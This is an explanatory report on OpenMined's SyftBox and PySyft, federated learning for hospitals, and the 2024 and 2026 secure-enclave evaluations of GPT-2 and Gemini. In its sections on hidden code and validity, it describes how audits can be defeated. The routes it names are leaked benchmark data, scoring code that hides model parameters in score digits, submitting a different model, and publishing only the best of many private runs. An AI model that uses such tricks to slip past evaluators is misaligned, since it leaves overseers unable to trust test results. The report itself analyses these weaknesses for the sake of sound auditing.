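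OpenMined's documentation does not make clear whether PySyft v2 will replace SyftBox. In its comparison of the two, OpenMined marks both as ready for production, and syft-flwr supports both. The same page lists "no dependency on OpenMined infrastructure" among the advantages of PySyft v2, the newer system, which may indicate that OpenMined is moving toward it.

### How widely people use SyftBox

There is little public evidence that anyone outside OpenMined uses SyftBox for real research. OpenMined lists hospital research, fraud detection and government statistics as possible applications of syft-flwr, but names no organisation that has used it for them. OpenMined also invites teams to build production systems on SyftBox with its help.

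The best-known projects used the older PySyft. OpenMined names the US Census Bureau, the Italian and Canadian statistics offices and the United Nations Statistics Division as partners in a project on analysing restricted statistics across countries. No title in OpenMined's list of user stories, which runs to March 2026, mentions SyftBox.

GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow, show a similar gap. On 7 February 2026, OpenMined's repository for the Go version of SyftBox had 19 stars and 8 forks (copies other users make to work on). OpenMined's PySyft repository had about 9,900 stars in July 2026.

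Stars measure interest rather than use. The comparison is also unfair to SyftBox because PySyft had been collecting stars since 2017, while the Go repository was ten months old and had replaced an earlier one in Python. PySyft v2 uses the old PySyft repository, so the 9,900 stars are weak evidence of interest in the new version. The latest code change in the February record was made on the day of the record, so it is too early to tell from that record whether work on SyftBox has stopped.

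SyftBox has few known users, which is not unusual. Süwer and colleagues cite a review of 612 studies of federated learning in healthcare, of which only 5.2% involved real clinical applications.

### What hospitals would need

Süwer and colleagues blame part of this gap on the software. They checked 14 existing systems, including PySyft, against five requirements, but did not check SyftBox or syft-flwr.

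| Requirement | Meaning | PySyft |
|---|---|---|
| Common data format | The software converts each hospital's records to a shared format and checks the values | Not met |
| Secure access | Hospitals control access, connections are encrypted, outside code runs in isolation, and the system logs all access to patient data | Met |
| Reusable workflows | The software stores each version of an analysis so that others can run it again | Partly met |
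| Finding suitable patients | Researchers can ask all hospitals at once how many suitable patients they have, without seeing records | Partly met |
| Traceability | The software automatically links each result to the code, data and approvals behind it | Partly met |

The diabetes tutorial avoids the first requirement because both partitions come from the same table. Real hospitals may record the same measurement differently. For example, a glucose level of 126 milligrams per decilitre is the same as 7 millimoles per litre, and a model trained on a mixture of the two units would treat patients with the same glucose level as very different.

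The mark Süwer and colleagues give PySyft for secure access looks generous, because they do not explain how it meets their conditions on isolating code and logging access to patient data.

Flower fully met the traceability requirement but only partly met the secure access requirement, in part because hospitals could not approve particular uses of their data. OpenMined's syft-flwr adds that approval step, so the two together might score better than Flower alone. However, Flower also lacks a common data format, and syft-flwr does not appear to add one.

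FL-Net met all five requirements, but none of the 14 other systems did. That is unsurprising, since FL-Net's developers chose the requirements and judged the other systems from published descriptions. Their training experiments ran on a single server that simulated separate hospitals. They plan to test FL-Net at 10 hospitals in nine countries.

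## Testing AI models that outsiders may not see: the pilots of 2024 and 2026

A hospital that joins a federated study only has to protect its patient data, but an outside test of a commercial AI model involves secrets on both sides. The developer wants to keep the model's weights (the parameters it learned in training) private, because anyone with a copy could run the model. The evaluator wants to keep the test prompts private, because a developer that saw them could train the model to do well on them. Normally, either the evaluator has to send its prompts to the developer or the developer has to hand over the weights.

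OpenMined and its partners ran tests in 2024 and 2026 that used secure enclaves to protect both secrets. In their published accounts, they name PySyft as the software, not SyftBox. There is no public evidence that anyone has used SyftBox itself to audit an AI model.

### Why evaluators hide their prompts

Test questions often leak into training data, sometimes by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models it covered. Another cited study found that leaks raise scores and that the effect grows with model size.

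An evaluator who uses the developer's online interface sends every prompt in readable form. The developer can promise by contract not to log the prompts, but the evaluator has to trust the developer to keep that promise and make no mistakes. Evaluators can rarely get the model's weights instead. Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights in order to keep a benchmark secret.

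OpenMined's earlier work with online platforms, which protected only the companies' information, was part of the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments and online companies formed after the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand. According to *OpenMined*, a case study on the British government's website, PySyft let four outside researchers query logs from the recommendation systems of Dailymotion and LinkedIn without seeing the records, and it applied differential privacy to the answers. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* reports that the researchers found Dailymotion's algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. Dailymotion reviewed the researchers' code before running it, so this arrangement would not have suited someone who needed to keep test questions secret.

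### The 2024 trial with public data

In 2024, OpenMined tried a two-sided arrangement with the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Both partners used public material, so neither risked anything confidential. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old language model that anyone can download, as a stand-in for its own models. The Institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a dataset of biology questions and answers.

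Each organisation ran a PySyft server on its own cluster of machines. A third copy of PySyft ran in an enclave on Microsoft's Azure cloud, on a computer with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100, an AI chip. A researcher wrote the test code against mock versions of the model and the questions, and both organisations reviewed and approved the code. The enclave then received the real files over encrypted connections, ran the code, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

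Writing and approving the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%, and people spent the rest reaching agreement. The total does not appear to include setting up the clusters or getting permission inside each organisation, which would probably take much longer.

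The trial showed that a company and a government body could jointly approve a computation and have an enclave run it. But the researcher could see GPT-2's full architecture, which a company would want to hide in its own models. Participants also found the security checks too technical and wanted something as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser. The trial used a small model, so it left open whether the timing of messages between chips in a larger cluster could leak information about a model.

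### How an enclave proves what it is running

An enclave hides its memory from the computer's operator, but the participants in a test also need proof that the enclave is running the program they agreed on.

To keep data private, the chip creates a temporary key each time the enclave starts and encrypts the enclave's memory with it. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.

To show what it is running, the enclave produces an attestation report. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware through the operating system to PySyft, the layer below it computes a hash of the new layer. The chip signs the hashes with a private key, which it derives from secret numbers that the manufacturer built into it. In the procedure that Trask, Messing and colleagues describe, each participant makes these checks before sending any data:

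| Check | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The signature traces back to the chip maker's certificate | A forged report from an ordinary computer |
| The report includes a random number that the participant has just sent | An old report, reused after someone changed the software |
| The hashes match the expected values | Software that the participant has not agreed to |
| The encrypted connection uses the public key in the report | A connection to a different machine |

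The participant also has to know which hashes to expect, which reproducible builds make possible. The developers publish the source code and set up the build process so that the same source always produces exactly the same file. Anyone can then rebuild the software and compare hashes, and one honest person who gets a different value can expose a substitution. Without reproducible builds, a participant can tell that the enclave is running some fixed software but not what that software does.

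Matching hashes do not make the software safe. If the approved operating system allowed remote logins, an administrator could log in after the check and copy the data. The enclave therefore needs a stripped-down operating system that disables the keyboard, screen and remote login, and tightly limits what programs can send out.

### Approving code that is partly hidden

Attestation is enough when both sides can read the whole program. For example, two millionaires might want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that compares two numbers, check that the enclave is running it, and send in their balances.

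An AI test is harder because the code can contain secrets. The developer's code for running the model may reveal how the model is built, and the evaluator's scoring code may reveal what the test is looking for. To address this, OpenMined's tool syft-restrict lets each side hide parts of its code and checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list. The list might include functions for adding or multiplying arrays of numbers in PyTorch, an open-source machine learning library, but not for opening a network connection. The other side cannot read the hidden code but knows that the code cannot send data out directly.

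The full procedure works as follows:

1. One party rents and starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off but no other privilege.
2. Both parties request an attestation report and check it.
3. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or the prompts.
4. Each party uploads its private files and its code, with any secret passages blacked out.
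5. Each party reviews the visible code and the confirmation from syft-restrict, then approves or refuses.
6. If both approve, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever party, or parties, they chose in advance.

This goes further than approval on an ordinary datasite, where only the data owner decides. But the allow-list does not control what the approved result contains. Hidden scoring code could use only arithmetic and still write one of the model's parameters into the last few digits of a score. The developer would also have to limit the size and precision of the results, or insist on reading the scoring code.

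### The 2026 tests of Gemini

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first tests of this kind on a proprietary model, in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the testers were the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that works on auditing AI companies, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI).

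AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark for harmful answers run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Outside suppliers had written them under non-disclosure agreements, and most members of the MLCommons working groups behind the benchmark had not seen them. Singapore AISI used its own private prompts, written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

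For the AILuminate test, Google streamed the weights into an enclave on Google Cloud with an Intel processor and one H100. AVERI encrypted the prompts, and its staff later decrypted the model's answers and judged them by hand. In the general scheme that Trask, Messing and colleagues outline, the evaluator receives only overall scores, but AVERI needed the answers themselves to judge them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the answers in either test.

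| | 2024 trial | AVERI, 2026 | Singapore AISI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | PySyft | PySyft 0.10.x | PySyft |
| Model | GPT-2 (public) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (proprietary) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (proprietary) |
| Prompts | CAMEL-bio (public) | AILuminate reserve set (private) | Own set (private) |
| Number of prompts | 5 rows | Not given | Not given |
| Cloud | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud | Google Cloud |
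| Safety results | None | Not given | Not given |
| Cost | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Trask, Messing and colleagues report that the tests took place, but not how long they lasted or how safe Gemini turned out to be. All the organisations involved contributed to the paper, and half of its 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, including Trask, who also lists OpenMined.

The tests did not use every protection in the design. Google's code for running Gemini relies on proprietary functions, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code or confirm that the hidden parts called only permitted functions. Google told AVERI about this limitation, and AVERI accepted it.

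The attestation also had two gaps. Google publishes the source code and expected hashes of the enclave's operating system, and outsiders have validated the process for building it. But each build requires private signing keys, so nobody outside Google can reproduce it. The participants also relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report.

### How well "double-blind" fits

The term "double-blind" comes from medicine, where neither patients nor researchers in such a trial know who is receiving the treatment. The Gemini tests were not blind in that sense, because AVERI's staff knew whose model they were judging, and any opinion they held of Google could have affected their judgements. "Mutual secrecy", which Trask, Messing and colleagues also use, describes the arrangement better.

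The term suggests more symmetry than the tests had, even if it refers only to secrecy. Enclaves are usually defended on the grounds that a cloud company could read a customer's data only by colluding with the chip maker, and has little reason to do so. In the Gemini tests, however, the cloud company was Google, the developer from which the evaluators wanted to hide their prompts. Google owned both the model and the machine, and it checked the machine's attestation. The evaluators had to send their prompts to Google's cloud, which the model's weights never had to leave.

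Google could have seen the prompts only by subverting its own security systems or misusing code that AVERI could not inspect. There is no evidence that it did either, but Isaac and colleagues' flat statement that Google cannot see the prompts is too strong. This is still much better protection than sending the prompts through an ordinary interface. Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge that the setup requires extra trust in Google and plan to revisit it. A future test could use another company's cloud, as the 2024 trial did, or an independent attestation service.

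All such tests also require participants to trust the chip maker, Intel or AMD, because the lowest layers of an enclave's software are closed-source. Trask, Messing and colleagues argue that participants already trust the same company to vouch for the attestation. They add that the closed layers are identical for every customer, which makes it hard for a cloud operator to use them against a particular target. This is more reassuring about deliberate traps than about ordinary flaws. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues list several kinds of past attack on secure hardware, including some that infer secrets from side effects such as timing.

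A recent leak suggests that using enclaves does not guarantee privacy in practice. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) describes a campaign in which a security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to many providers, disconnected three of them afterwards. One was apparently Phala, which runs models only in enclaves. Such a leak does not necessarily mean that the hardware failed, since the software around it can also expose prompts. Miller also describes public logs of attestation reports, which let outsiders check later what a machine was running. In AI tests, such logs would let the public check this without relying on the participants' word.

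### Speed, size and cost

Trask, Messing and colleagues put the enclave's computing overhead at less than 5%. They took the figure from a 2023 article by NVIDIA, which makes the H100, and did not measure it in the Gemini tests. The report on the 2024 trial also gives a cited figure of under 5%, not a measured one.

In another prototype, *Attestable Audits* (2025) ran three safety benchmarks on a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. The enclave doubled the cost because it needed either a larger machine or some of the existing machine's processor cores. Limited memory also forced the researchers to compress the model, which made it less accurate. The system ran on ordinary processors rather than an H100, so the result doesn't contradict NVIDIA's figure, but it does show that the bill can rise much more than the chip slows down.

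In January 2026, before Google announced its tests, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* that PySyft with enclaves had so far worked only for a small language model, and that it would need "significant efficiency improvements" to be practical for the most advanced systems. Four of them, including Brundage, later co-wrote the paper on the Gemini tests.

That later paper instead identifies legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. The 2024 timings support this, but only for a tiny model and five questions. Commercial practice also offers some support. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites a Microsoft service that already runs language models in enclaves, and concludes that the approach is becoming practical.

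The Gemini tests only partly resolve the concern about efficiency, because Flash-Lite is a lightweight model that runs on a single H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes, which would fill 25 H100s and leave no room for the computation itself. Trask, Messing and colleagues name clusters of many machines with encrypted connections as their next step. The 2024 team expected new leaks through timing in such clusters.

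### Secrecy and validity

A secret benchmark is harder to cheat on, but it can still be a poor test. The prompts might miss important dangers, or the people judging the answers might apply the criteria inconsistently. Other researchers can look for such faults in a public benchmark, but they have to rely on whoever runs a private one. Truong, Wang and colleagues warn in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that private benchmarks create trust problems of their own. An enclave could let a second evaluator examine the prompts without passing them to the developer, but someone would still have to choose that evaluator.

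The evaluator also needs to know that it is testing the right model. Attestation can confirm which software is running, but the weights are private. Trask, Messing and colleagues describe no check that the weights in the enclave were the ones behind Google's public product, so a developer could in principle submit a safer version. To guard against this, the developer could publish a hash of the weights when it releases a model, and the enclave could then confirm a match without revealing them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar commitment for audits in general.

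Secrecy also does not stop a developer from choosing which results to publish. Trask, Messing and colleagues mention one company that tried 27 private versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, and then published the best score. A developer could do the same with enclave tests unless the evaluator had the right to publish every result.

For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security and its decisions about safety, and not just test one model at a time. Enclave tests could be one part of such an audit. Their clearest benefit is that, if the protection holds, AVERI can reuse the same AILuminate prompts on next year's models without wondering whether the developers have trained on them.

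### Government and philanthropic support

The US government became involved a few months before the Gemini announcement. In *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (27 March 2026), the US standards agency NIST announced a research agreement between OpenMined and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's centre for testing AI. They will use "PySyft and subsequent advances" to study how to evaluate AI systems when the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential. NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards. The announcement includes no budget, timetable or list of models to test, and the agreement does not oblige any AI company to take part.

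Most of the known money comes from philanthropy. According to *OpenMined software for AI audits*, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) recommended $6 million for software that gives outside researchers and auditors access to advanced AI systems. Good Ventures, a foundation that acts on Open Philanthropy's recommendations, lists a later grant of $10,943,400 over two years for using PySyft and secure enclaves to evaluate frontier models. OpenMined credits Open Philanthropy's support with taking the work from early prototypes to the Gemini tests.
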